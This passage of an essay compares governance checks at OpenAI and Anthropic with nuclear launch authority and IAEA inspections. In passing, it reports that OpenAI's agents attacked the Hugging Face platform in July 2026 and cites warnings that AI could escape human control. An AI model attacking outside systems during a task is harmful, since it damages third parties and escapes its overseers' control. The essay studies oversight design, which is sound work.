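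Altman disputed some of the episodes and said he did not recall others. He also described himself as a people pleaser and said he had changed. Farrow told WNYC Studios that he leaned towards this less sinister explanation. Critics also alleged that OpenAI's leaders had considered having China, Russia and the United States bid against each other for its technology. OpenAI replied that this was just one of many ideas it had considered for a time.

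Altman's motives matter a great deal in judging his character, but less in designing a board. Directors who receive false information will make bad decisions whether the person who gave it wanted power or wanted to be liked.

In May 2026 an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment without deciding their merits. Musk said he would appeal. A ruling on the merits would have concerned what OpenAI owed as a charity, and might still not have resolved whether Altman misled his directors.

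### The restructuring of 2025

Investors soon gained more influence over OpenAI's structure. The Fletcher School reports that in late 2024 they invested $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional for-profit business. OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the company.

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could intervene because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who for OpenAI are all of humanity (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI, it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control.

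The October 2025 deal removed the cap on profits and made the company a public benefit corporation, a for-profit business that must also pursue a stated mission. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion. OpenAI's *Our structure* says Microsoft holds roughly 27%, and employees and other investors hold 47%. The foundation, which oversees the company, will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, so it too can lose money if a safety delay lowers the company's value.

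The foundation owns only 26% of the company but controls it through a special class of shares, which gives it the sole right to appoint directors and the power to remove them. The attorneys general also obtained a rule that, on safety and security matters, directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and releases models. It can halt a release, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is not allowed to sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

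The deal required the foundation to have, within a year, a second director who served only on its own board. In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

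That leaves nine of the foundation's 11 directors on both boards, which the *OpenAI Report Card* criticizes. Replacing the company's board would take six votes, so at least four would have to come from its own members.

The safety committee has used its smaller powers. Kolter testified in the Musk trial that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that it had met no pushback. His testimony partly answers Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. The committee's record also fits Madison's suspicion that officials hesitate to use an extreme power, since delaying a model is much easier than dismissing a chief executive.

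But nobody outside OpenAI knows when or why the committee asked for those delays. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members had any dedicated staff. It also could not determine whether the company had told the committee about earlier security failures before OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

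### Who can enforce the new terms

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is between the attorney general and OpenAI's nonprofit. If they disagree about its terms, a court in San Francisco decides. Employees, customers and members of the public have no right to enforce it. They can only publish criticism or ask the attorney general to act.

The attorney general has better access than the public. The foundation must give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or gives up its sole right to appoint the company's directors. He can hire experts to review such a change at the foundation's expense, and senior company staff must be available to meet his office every quarter. Notice does not give him a veto, so if he objects, he may still have to persuade a court.

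Other protections depend on OpenAI enforcing them against itself. The safety committee's right to approve the company's actions comes from a contract between the foundation and the company. The attorney general must receive a copy, but Not For Private Gain says OpenAI has not made the contract's terms public. If the company broke the contract, the foundation would have to act against a company whose board includes most of the foundation's directors. The company's board must have a majority of independent directors, but the board itself decides whether a director's outside interests compromise his judgment.

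The public can at least check whether OpenAI publishes the annual progress report it promised. It will also see some findings from the outside evaluators that OpenAI signed agreements with in November 2026. California sued OpenAI over its safety record that month, so the state is evidently willing to go to court.

Voters elect the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and a successor may care less about OpenAI than Bonta or Jennings does. The California memorandum has no expiry date, but a future attorney general could end it with OpenAI's written consent.

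## Anthropic: a company that writes its own constraints

Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI, where Dario Amodei had written most of the charter. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. His answer would have reassured customers who feared losing a supplier over a weekend, but it is less reassuring to anyone who wants a board to be able to remove a chief executive it no longer trusts.

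Anthropic offers the public two constraints that it created itself. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of outsiders who choose some of the company's directors. The Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what protections Anthropic should have in place as its models become more dangerous. How well either one constrains the company depends largely on who can change it.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

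Like OpenAI's for-profit company, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects and its mission of developing advanced AI responsibly. Anthropic says in its account of the Trust that it wanted a stronger check on directors, because the law lets them consider the public but doesn't make them accountable to it. In 2023 it therefore gave the Trust a new class of stock that pays nothing and can be used only to elect and remove certain directors. The five trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company.

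Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health, chairs the Trust. Another trustee, Ben Bernanke, ran the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. When Anthropic announced his appointment, it stressed his knowledge of how economies react to disruption. Under the original design, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. This stops Amodei from picking his overseers, although Anthropic picked the first ones. It also means that nobody outside the Trust can replace trustees who are timid or badly informed.

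Anthropic gave its investors a way to overrule the trustees. The Trust's designers explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a large enough majority of stockholders would act as a check on the trustees, and that the required majority would grow over time. Some check was sensible, since nobody knew how the trustees would behave. But Anthropic did not publish the details, and a critic complained in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the company had never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In June 2026, Fortune still called the investors' power a "kill switch" in an article on a Harvard law paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's.

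### Seven seats on the board

More of the rules became public in October 2026 in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a US company makes before it sells shares to the public. Investors buy Class A shares, with one vote each. The Trust "generally" elects a majority of the directors through its Class T stock. The founders jointly own Founder LLC, whose single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of every director the Trust doesn't choose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the founders' own shareholdings, which add up to only about 9% of the company.

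The Trust's majority on the board depends on one seat. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that there are seven directors. The Trust elects three, and shareholders, in practice the founders, elect another three. The Trust nominates the seventh but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

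The Trust can count on three of the seven board votes. The prospectus gives it no power to dismiss Amodei directly, and its directors would need a fourth vote from someone the founders had accepted. That person might still vote to dismiss him, and the Trust could then refuse to remove that director. But a founder who helps choose the deciding director will naturally prefer someone who seems unlikely to vote that way.

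Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq's rules normally call for independent directors to do that job, but they exempt companies controlled by a single shareholder. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic qualifies because the Trust elects most of the board. The Trust's formal power therefore allows a founder to sit on the committee that limits that power.

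Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can also overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. Non-founder employees vote on such matters through a separate class of shares, with votes allotted almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has given a coalition of leaders and staff, like the one that defeated OpenAI's board, a legal way to overrule the Trust.

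These rules protect the company well against investors. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis cites Twitter, whose directors had to accept Elon Musk's high offer even if they thought him the wrong owner. Anthropic's directors could refuse a similar offer. The rules do much less to protect the public against a mistake the founders make together. The seven founders have worked together for years and left OpenAI as a group, so a majority vote among them is a weaker safeguard than one among seven strangers.

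The filing calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Under its rules, once most of them have left, their special share disappears and the Trust gains control. This deals with the problem of succession that worried Hume. But Mowshowitz expects the handover to happen long after the period when Anthropic thinks AI will transform the world, so the independent Trust would take charge after the most important decisions had been made.

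### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. It borrowed the idea of biosafety levels, which tell laboratories how carefully to handle different germs. For example, if a model could substantially help someone planning a catastrophe, Anthropic had to block that use before releasing the model and make the model's weights harder to steal. If its models improved faster than its protections, Anthropic would pause training until the protections caught up.

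Under a 2024 revision of the policy, staff tested a model and reported on whether it had reached a capability threshold, such as the ability to help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer then made the final judgment and informed the board and the Trust. The same two people proposed changes to the policy, and the board approved them after consulting the Trust, which had no veto. The current scaling officer is Sam McCandlish, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He is a co-founder and, like Amodei, has a vote in Founder LLC.

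The policy did affect what Anthropic released. In May 2025 the company launched Claude Opus 4 with the stricter protections, including filters against questions about biological weapons. It had not established that the model needed them, but the policy required them because the company could no longer rule the danger out. Eight days before the launch, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard that the model had to meet, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. There may have been good engineering reasons for this, but an outsider would find them easier to believe if the company had not changed the standard so soon before it had to meet it.

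Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic now publishes safety improvement plans and regular risk reports, and it has dropped its promise to pause whenever its protections are inadequate. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Some protections planned for later models, such as security against the most capable states, were more than one company could achieve alone. The US government also had little interest in rules that would bind everyone. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, told TIME that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors raced ahead.

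The critics object that a promise doesn't bind a company that can rewrite it. Anthropic kept the pledge while that required fairly little sacrifice, and dropped it when a pause had become a real possibility. In its defence, the company had reserved the right from the start to revise the policy, and it announced the change openly. Even without a penalty, a published promise has some force, because a company that breaks it loses some credibility. Anthropic seems to have lost little, at least among investors, who valued it at well over a trillion dollars nine months later.

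A related weakness is that Anthropic writes the new risk reports itself. METR, an evaluator with access to internal data, found that the August public report understated how much AI development at the company was speeding up.

A company can bind itself more tightly than this and still correct mistakes. It could let the board strengthen the policy at any time but require the Trust's consent to weaken it, or it could delay any weakening by six months. Either rule would have given outsiders a chance to object before the May 2025 and February 2026 changes.

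### Does a pause only help less careful rivals?

Kaplan's argument is serious, but it depends on how likely a pause is to give a rival the lead and how much more dangerous that rival would be. Suppose only the leading company's next model could cause a disaster, and the chance that it does is 2% if Anthropic leads and rushes, 1% if Anthropic leads after a pause, and 4% if a careless rival leads. If pausing has a probability *q* of giving that rival the lead, the risk after a pause is (1 − *q*) × 1% + *q* × 4%, or 1% + 3*q*%. Pausing is then safer than rushing as long as *q* is below one third. If the risk with the rival in the lead is also 2%, pausing is never worse than rushing.

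The argument therefore holds only if Anthropic is quite likely to lose the lead by pausing and whoever takes over is a good deal less careful.

In 2022 Anthropic held back an early version of Claude, its chatbot, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race started anyway. This supports Kaplan, since one company's restraint did not restrain the others. But Anthropic later caught up. Mowshowitz describes a poor third quarter in 2026, when Anthropic's models fell behind in practical quality and its revenue grew by "only" 45% in three months. He thought its next model, Opus 5.5, put it clearly ahead again. Both episodes count against the idea that a delay of a few months is fatal, though neither shows what a year's pause would do.

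The second fact is harder to establish. Anthropic has had incidents of its own, and its wish to keep going makes it a poor judge of whether its rivals are worse. Outsiders can't compare the companies' precautions without similar access to each company.

This is also in tension with Amodei's view that a leading company can pull others towards safer practice. That has happened to some extent, with OpenAI publishing a comparable framework within three months of Anthropic's first policy and Google DeepMind following within eight. If rivals copy a leader's caution, they might copy a pause too. Amodei could answer that they copy only what customers and recruits reward, and that nobody rewards a company for stopping. But rivals also copy exceptions. In 2025 OpenAI gave itself room to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar ones, much as Anthropic had in 2024.

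The exception for a company without a significant lead would do the most harm in a close race. If two companies are level and both follow this rule, neither has to pause, however dangerous their models become. They could avoid this by each promising to pause if the other does.

The best evidence would come from an actual pause. Kaplan's view would be supported if a company stopped for several months and a rival with measurably weaker safeguards took the lead and kept it, and weakened if rivals slowed down too or the company soon caught up. Outside evaluators would need to apply the same tests at several companies.

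### What public shareholders change

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that it had completed the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. At the end of the first day, the company was worth about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

The new shareholders can't outvote the founders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the filing's warning to them that Anthropic may make decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests". It may delay or give up a product for the public's benefit. Anthropic also warns that AI could lead to new biological weapons or develop beyond people's ability to understand and control it. Companies list risks like these partly to protect themselves from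 lawsuits, so the warnings permit Anthropic to put safety first but don't require it to.

A public listing gives shareholders a little more power in court. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against its other duties. At a private company they need 2% of the shares, which would have cost about $19 billion at Anthropic's valuation in May. At a listed company, $2 million worth is enough. A rich person could now sue because they were worried about safety or because they thought Anthropic was too cautious. Judges would probably side with the directors in either case, because the law protects a decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and chose something a sensible person could have chosen.

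The stronger pressure is financial. Employees' savings now rise and fall with a share price they can check every day. Anthropic also owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly in contracts it can't cancel, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. That is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with annual revenue of about $67 billion at the latest quarterly rate. Anthropic could pause training and keep selling its existing models, and it had $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. But it could not comfortably pay for the computing if it stopped growing for long.

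On the day of the listing, Amodei promised not to give in to such pressure. In a statement printed in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he said Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control. This sounds much like the 2023 pledge, with no exception for a company that lacks a lead. Mowshowitz, however, took the filing to mean that, apart from letting in embedded evaluators, Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. In his summary, the filing also says that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. The public statement and the filing for shareholders give rather different accounts, but neither obliges Amodei to stop.

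### Amodei's own powers

Amodei has said he shouldn't have this much power. In November 2025 he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies" and a few people. When the interviewer asked who had elected him and Altman, he said no one had. He also called for regulation, as he has many times since.

Dario Amodei has less formal power than some other technology founders. He holds one of seven board seats and one of seven votes in Founder LLC, where he needs three colleagues' votes for a majority. But he also runs the company, and the 2024 policy made him one of the two people who judged whether a model was dangerous. At most 17 people hold formal power to govern Anthropic, counting every founder, trustee and director. That is still a small group, and the founders chose many of its other members or can block their appointment.

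He may reasonably think he can't hand these decisions to a government that doesn't want them. The founders may also fear that inexperienced trustees would wreck the company, as OpenAI's directors nearly did. But they could give up the veto over the seventh director, or let the Trust block any weakening of the safety policy. Neither step needs a new law or a rival's cooperation, and neither would by itself slow Anthropic down.

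## Nuclear launch orders: two-person checks below, one person's decision at the top

Among Anthropic's founders, Amodei needs three colleagues' votes to get his way. The president of the United States can order a nuclear attack without anyone's agreement. The country trusts the president with that decision but checks everyone who handles the weapons, and the officers who would carry out the order can't launch a missile alone.

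### What stops everyone else

Nuclear weapons must always work when the president gives the order and must never go off otherwise. Specialists call this the "always-never" dilemma (Kos and Gibbons, 2025, *A Sobering Duty*). Most of the checks below the president are meant to keep weapons from going off without that order.

Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or the means of launching one. Two officers in an underground bunker control land-based missiles, and both must turn their keys at the same moment. This stops one officer who is disturbed, bribed or mistaken, but not two who act together. The Air Force therefore requires two of the five crews that share each squadron of 50 missiles to vote for a launch by turning their keys, according to *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists (Knight-Boyle, 2025). A submarine launch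 reportedly takes four people.

Permissive action links are locks that keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. They guard against people who have a weapon but no permission to use it, such as thieves or a rogue unit. The bombs had no such locks in 1948, when President Harry Truman said he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. Until 1997, submarine crews were technically able to fire without hearing from their superiors.

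The military also screens the people who work with the weapons. Under its Personnel Reliability Program, commanders can take someone off nuclear duty for warning signs such as drug abuse or serious psychological trouble. This makes misuse less likely among people who need access to do their jobs, but the program does not cover the president.

The crews' vote also makes it harder for crews to block the president's order. Two of the five crews' votes are enough to launch the missiles, even if the other three crews refuse.

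### What the president's code proves

A military aide follows the president everywhere with a case of strike plans and communications equipment. To give an order, the president reads a code from a card known as the "biscuit" to a command center, probably the one at the Pentagon. The code proves only that the caller is the president, not that he is sober, that he has understood any warning of an attack, or that the warning is real. The command center then sends the crews a message of about 150 characters, which they compare with codes from a safe. Land-based missiles could launch two minutes later, and nobody can call them back.

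Officers must refuse an illegal order. Under the laws of armed conflict, an attack must be militarily necessary, distinguish military targets from civilians, and not cause civilian harm out of proportion to its purpose. A foolish order can still be legal. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Knight-Boyle that a strike killing 7 million Russian civilians could be proportionate if it would save 170 million Americans, though someone would have to show that it would save them.

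Few officers could make that judgment. A missile crew underground doesn't know why the order came and must presume it is lawful. Senior officers at the command center and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, have the real opportunity to object. Robert Kehler, who once held that job at Strategic Command, says he would have asked what was going on and why the president was discussing nuclear weapons at all. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, legal doubts are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. An officer who refuses and turns out to be wrong has disobeyed a lawful order, which in wartime carries a maximum penalty of death.

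Kehler and Weaver both think it very unlikely that a president could start a nuclear war out of nowhere. Weaver worries more about one who becomes erratic during a war, when a nuclear strike is easier to justify and officers have less reason to find the request strange.

### From restraint to speed

Sole authority began as a way to prevent nuclear attacks. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, drafted the order to bomb Hiroshima, and the secretary of war and the Army's chief of staff approved it. Truman did not personally issue the order, and Groves later described his part as "noninterference". On August 10, 1945, the day after the Nagasaki bombing, Groves reported that another bomb would be ready in about a week. The chief of staff wrote back that nobody was to use it on Japan without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that the thought of killing another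 100,000 people was too horrible.

The original reason for the arrangement was therefore civilian control over the generals, but speed became the main reason during the Cold War. The Congressional Research Service says that missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in half that time. The military would need some of that time to confirm the attack and launch a response, so the president might have less than ten minutes to decide.

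But President Dwight Eisenhower responded to the need for speed in the 1950s by letting more people make the decision, so that need doesn't favor giving it to the president alone. He gave air defense forces advance permission to use nuclear weapons against enemy bombers, and in 1959 he let some commanders respond to a major attack if they couldn't reach him in time. Standing orders later called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, whichever country was responsible. In 1968 all the advisers at a White House meeting urged President Lyndon Johnson to revise those orders, and he did. Later administrations withdrew the remaining permissions, apparently finishing in 1992. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually recognized that the risks outweighed the benefits. Better warning and communications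 also made it easier to return the decision to the president.

### When officials doubted the president

Presidents' behavior since 1945 gives some reason to trust them. Kos and Gibbons studied every president from Truman to Joe Biden and found that the presidents were horrified by plans for total nuclear war. Many made nuclear threats but tried to avoid carrying them out, and none has used nuclear weapons since Nagasaki. Still, fourteen people are a small sample, so their restraint is weak evidence of how the next president will act.

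Senior officials have apparently twice doubted the president enough to improvise a check. In 1974, as the Watergate scandal threatened Richard Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told military officials to come to him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a launch. Knight-Boyle's source is a 2014 newspaper obituary of Schlesinger, and the story seems to rest largely on Schlesinger's own recollection.

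The second episode is better documented. After a crowd attacked the Capitol on January 6, 2021, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told officers in the nuclear command system to call him if an order came from President Donald Trump. Milley later defended his actions before Congress and explained in a memo that he was in the "chain of communication" as the president's adviser, though not in the chain of command. By that account, he was reminding officers of a normal consultation. A less generous reading is that an unelected general was trying to interfere with the president's control of the weapons, the sort of military initiative Truman wanted to prevent.

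Nixon and Trump gave no launch order in these episodes, so nobody knows whether the improvised checks would have worked. Officers had no legal duty to obey Schlesinger's or Milley's instructions if the president told them otherwise. Larry Johnson, a retired CIA analyst, offered weaker evidence in April 2026 when he claimed that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had stopped Trump from accessing the nuclear codes. International Business Times UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* notes that his account conflicts with established procedure, and the White House called it false.

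That same month, during the war with Iran, Trump had posted that "a whole civilization will die tonight". *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons*, a 2026 Los Angeles Times opinion article, questions whether an officer's refusal is much of a check on a president willing to fire anyone in his way. The people who would have to refuse a president all work for him, and he can replace generals more easily than judges.

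### Arkhipov and Petrov

The best-known evidence for individual judgment comes from two Soviet officers. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US forces were hunting the submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2012) show that crews on the Soviet submarines endured extreme heat and failing equipment. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer, happened to be aboard B-59. Vadim Orlov, another officer aboard, credited him with stopping the captain, Valentin Savitsky, from using the torpedo.

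The torpedo and the danger were real, but it is less clear how close Savitsky came to firing. Arkhipov described the night at a conference in 1997. The National Security Archive says his account "implicitly confirms" that the captain could have used the torpedo, but according to a press report in its collection, Arkhipov played down both his own role and how close Savitsky came. He said a US aircraft's searchlights had blinded the men on the bridge, and the captain might have dived by instinct and assumed he was under attack. In some versions, Arkhipov also persuaded Savitsky to surface, but Ross reports that the historian Serhii Plokhy found two officers' accounts that suggest the submarine surfaced because its batteries were running low.

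If Orlov was right, Arkhipov's story supports having a second person involved in the decision at least as much as it supports relying on one person's good sense. The captain had a colleague senior enough to argue with him only because Arkhipov happened to be on that submarine.

Stanislav Petrov had good reasons to dismiss the false missile warning in 1983. According to Physics Today, the computers reported only five missiles, and he expected a real American attack to involve a barrage. He also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. It is well established that he correctly reported a false alarm, but disputed whether he prevented a war. He could neither launch missiles nor stop others from launching them, his superiors had procedures for verifying alerts, and Soviet leaders may have intended to wait for nuclear explosions on their own soil before firing back.

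Part of what Petrov did can become a rule. The American warning system now checks satellite data against ground radar, and officers don't place much confidence in a warning until the two agree. Someone must still judge what to do when they disagree.

Near misses that ended well are poor evidence of whether individual judgment is safe or the officers were lucky. Suppose ten officers each face a false alarm, and each has a 5% chance of starting a war. There is a 60% chance that none of them does, and historians would then have only stories of wise officers. If each officer's chance of starting a war were 1%, the same record would be 90% likely. These stories also leave out the less memorable occasions when a lock or a second key stopped someone who wanted to act.

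### Adding a second key at the top

The president's legal authority to order a nuclear launch had not changed by late 2026. The Congressional Research Service says that he does not need agreement from Congress or the military, and that neither can overrule him. It also says that only the laws of armed conflict legally restrict him from using nuclear weapons first. His authority comes from his constitutional role as commander in chief. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) notes that it also reflects powers Congress gave him by statute. Whether Congress can limit this authority is unresolved.

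Several bills in Congress would limit the president's power to order a nuclear first strike. The Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act would ban spending on a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. Sirota, in *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*, thinks it would also help officers refuse an order, and this may be its best feature. Officers could check whether Congress had voted much more easily than they could decide whether millions of deaths were proportionate. Another bill would require the defense secretary to certify to Congress that a first-strike order was valid and legal. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would also require certification from the attorney general.

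Critics reply that extra approvals could delay the response to an imminent attack and make enemies and allies doubt American threats, according to a CSIS paper. The objection about delay doesn't apply to most of the proposals, because they treat first use and retaliation separately. But the two can be hard to tell apart. Under the Restricting First Use Act, a strike counts as first use until the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed a nuclear strike on the United States or an ally. Read literally, that could include an American launch while enemy missiles are still in the air. The objection about deterrence is stronger, because the United States reserves the option to use nuclear weapons first in defense of its allies. An invader might take that threat less seriously if it depended on a vote in Congress.

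Knight-Boyle raises other problems with requiring a second official. The defense secretary is unelected, owes his job to the president and might be dead or out of reach in a crisis. The risk that he is dead or out of reach looks the most manageable. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2020) points out that the vice president, and almost certainly others in the line of succession, already have their own cases and identity cards. If each of three officials had a one-in-ten chance of being unreachable, and those chances were independent, all three would be unreachable one time in a thousand. An attack on Washington could kill all three together, which is a reason to let the president retaliate alone but a much weaker reason to let him strike first alone.

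Others would give the president more time. William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Tom Collina want to take land-based missiles off alert so nobody can launch them within minutes of a false alarm. Weaver replies that the missiles' guidance systems often fail to restart after being switched off, and that in a crisis both sides would race to put their missiles back on alert.

Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best arrangement available while nuclear weapons exist, since every alternative has drawbacks. This seems too favorable to sole authority, which also has serious drawbacks. Being able to decide quickly does little to justify them when no attack is on its way.

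### What an AI developer can borrow

An executive deciding whether to train or release a model is more like a president considering a first strike than one facing incoming missiles, because she usually has days or weeks to decide. A rival may gain customers while she waits, but she can still release the model afterwards, whereas a president under attack who waits may lose his missiles on the ground. The delay from requiring a second approval would therefore do much less harm to a developer than to a president under attack. A second approval also would not override the voters' choice, since nobody elected the executive.

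Whoever approves the release of an AI model should check the decision itself, not just who made it. A form showing that the chief executive signed off only confirms who gave the order, as the president's card does. The engineer who puts the model online may know as little about its dangers as a missile crew knows about the reasons for a launch, so the power to refuse should belong to someone who has seen the test results. That person also needs a clear written condition to check and protection from being dismissed by the executive. Otherwise the company can find someone more willing to approve the release, much as two willing missile crews can carry out a launch that three others refuse.

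The nuclear model fits AI less well in other respects. A launch is a single, unmistakable act, but training takes months, and a model can do harm before anyone proposes to release it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Requiring a second person to approve the release would have come too late to prevent that harm. AI developers also need speed mainly to stop a system. An engineer who wrongly pauses a training run wastes some time and computing power, while a president who fails to respond to a real attack may weaken the threat that was meant to prevent it.

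## Nuclear inspections: from declared sites to undeclared ones

Locks and second keys help a government control its own weapons, but they don't show whether another country has kept a promise not to build any. Almost every country without nuclear weapons has made that promise under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check. It calls its system of accounting and inspection "safeguards".

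### From a declaration to the Security Council

A country under safeguards starts by declaring its nuclear material and the design of the plants that handle it. Plant operators then keep accounts, much as a bank does with money. If a store opens the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships out 15 kg, it should end with 105 kg. If it holds only 104 kg, the missing kilogram is "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

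MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A gap in a plant's accounts may only be measurement error, but at a large plant the error can be big enough to hide a theft. Suppose a plant extracts 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel and measures it to within 1%. Even if nobody has taken any, its accounts could be off by 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs.

Inspectors compare the accounts with the country's reports, count the containers, weigh some of them and send samples to a laboratory. Between visits they rely on cameras and seals. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it doesn't prevent it. If the seal is intact, the inspectors don't have to measure the contents again. To guard against copies, IAEA staff record the unique scratches inside a metal seal before they use it and compare them when it comes back.

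The IAEA decides how thoroughly to inspect based on how much material a bomb would take. Its "significant quantity" is roughly the amount from which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction most easily, makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and at least 20% of highly enriched uranium. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, the significant quantities allow for losses in manufacturing and are not critical masses. A bomb can also be made with less, as the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

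Suppose a store has 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A thief who wants 8 kg and empties whole containers must empty four. An inspector who measures 20 containers at random has about a 60% chance of picking at least one of the empty ones. To raise the chance to 90%, she has to measure 44.

How often inspectors visit depends on how quickly a country could turn the material into a weapon. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the IAEA cautiously assumes the country has already built and tested everything else the bomb needs. The agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within a month for separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in used fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium. In the basic scheme, inspectors therefore visit a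 plutonium store about twelve times a year, a used-fuel pond four times, and a stock of low-enriched uranium once. Even monthly visits may be too slow for plutonium metal, which the IAEA estimates a country could make into bomb parts in seven to ten days.

In Vienna, analysts compare the inspectors' findings with satellite images and other information. If they can't resolve a discrepancy, the agency's director general reports it to the Board of Governors, which represents 35 countries. The Board can declare a country in breach of its obligations and report it to the UN Security Council. Only the council can order sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

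The agency's member countries fund it, so its inspectors don't depend on the plants for their pay. But a country can reject individual inspectors, as Iran did with several of the most experienced ones in 2023. The system is also unequal, because the five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers choose which civilian plants to offer for inspection. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency vouched only for material in "selected facilities" in those five countries.

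### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had belonged to the NPT since the treaty began. In the 1980s inspectors went to the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year, checked the fuel for its research reactors and found it where it should be. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. One of their methods for enriching uranium used calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that the United States had used during the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient.

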